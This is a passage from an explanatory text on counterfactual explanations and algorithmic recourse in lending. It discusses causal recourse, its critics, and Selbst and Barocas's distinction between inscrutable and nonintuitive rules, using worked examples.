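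Another assumption is that the training data can show which change is easiest. A program might scale each feature by how much it varies among borrowers and rank $5,000 more income as a smaller step than one card fewer, but for Ruth it plainly isn't. The notices also leave out effects beyond this loan. Closing a card, for example, could leave her without money in an emergency.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model will stay the same and that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts. The lender that lost money on the card rule would probably change it, perhaps after Ruth had already closed her card. The prediction of a tree or rule list can also change and then change back as a feature increases. Under the Florida list, the prediction for a woman with two prior offences changes from "no arrest" to "arrest" when she turns 21, and back again when she turns 24.

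Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera deal with the side effects of actions in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). Recourse here means something a person can do to get a decision reversed. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. A counterfactual explanation that changes one number at a time would tell him to earn $100,000 or to have $30,000 in the bank. But suppose that people in his position save 30% of what they earn. A rise of $10,000 would then add $3,000 to his balance, giving

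$85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000,

so a salary of $85,000 is enough. Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest action that would change the decision once its effects on the person's other features have followed.

A tree contains no information about those effects, so someone has to supply it. In a 2020 paper with Julius von Kügelgen, the same researchers proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations that connect the features. A lender would find those equations hard to obtain, though a rough causal model may still give better advice than no model.

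Their method also looks only for ways to get approved. It could properly recommend that Ruth close a card, since that is easy and would get her approved. Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup have criticised causal recourse for this, and propose recommending actions that would improve the real outcome as well as the decision. For Ruth, that would mean steadier earnings. To recommend this, the lender would have to know what makes people default and replace a rule based only on cards.

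### Rules that are readable but make no sense

The card rule sounds sensible because many cards suggest many debts. "If the car is more than ten years old, refuse" is just as easy to read, but a refused borrower may not see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if people can't follow how it works, and nonintuitive if they can follow it but can't see why its features should bear on the outcome. Replacing a neural network with a short rule list solves only the problem of inscrutability.

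Selbst and Barocas think people usually want an explanation so they can judge whether a decision had a good basis, and that they do this by checking whether the explanation fits their intuitions. The card rule would easily pass this check, but a strange rule might fail it despite depending on a real cause that nobody has thought of. A lender that wanted fewer complaints could drop the features that puzzle people and keep the ones that seem obviously relevant. Its notices would be easier to accept, but nobody would be any closer to knowing why people default.

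They recommend explaining how people built the model as well as how it works. A lender would record why it chose its data and features, and which alternatives it considered. This record might be most useful to one of the 60 people with steady earnings and three or more cards, whose risk is only 5%. She could learn that the lender had never looked at how regularly people are paid, and send in her payslips.
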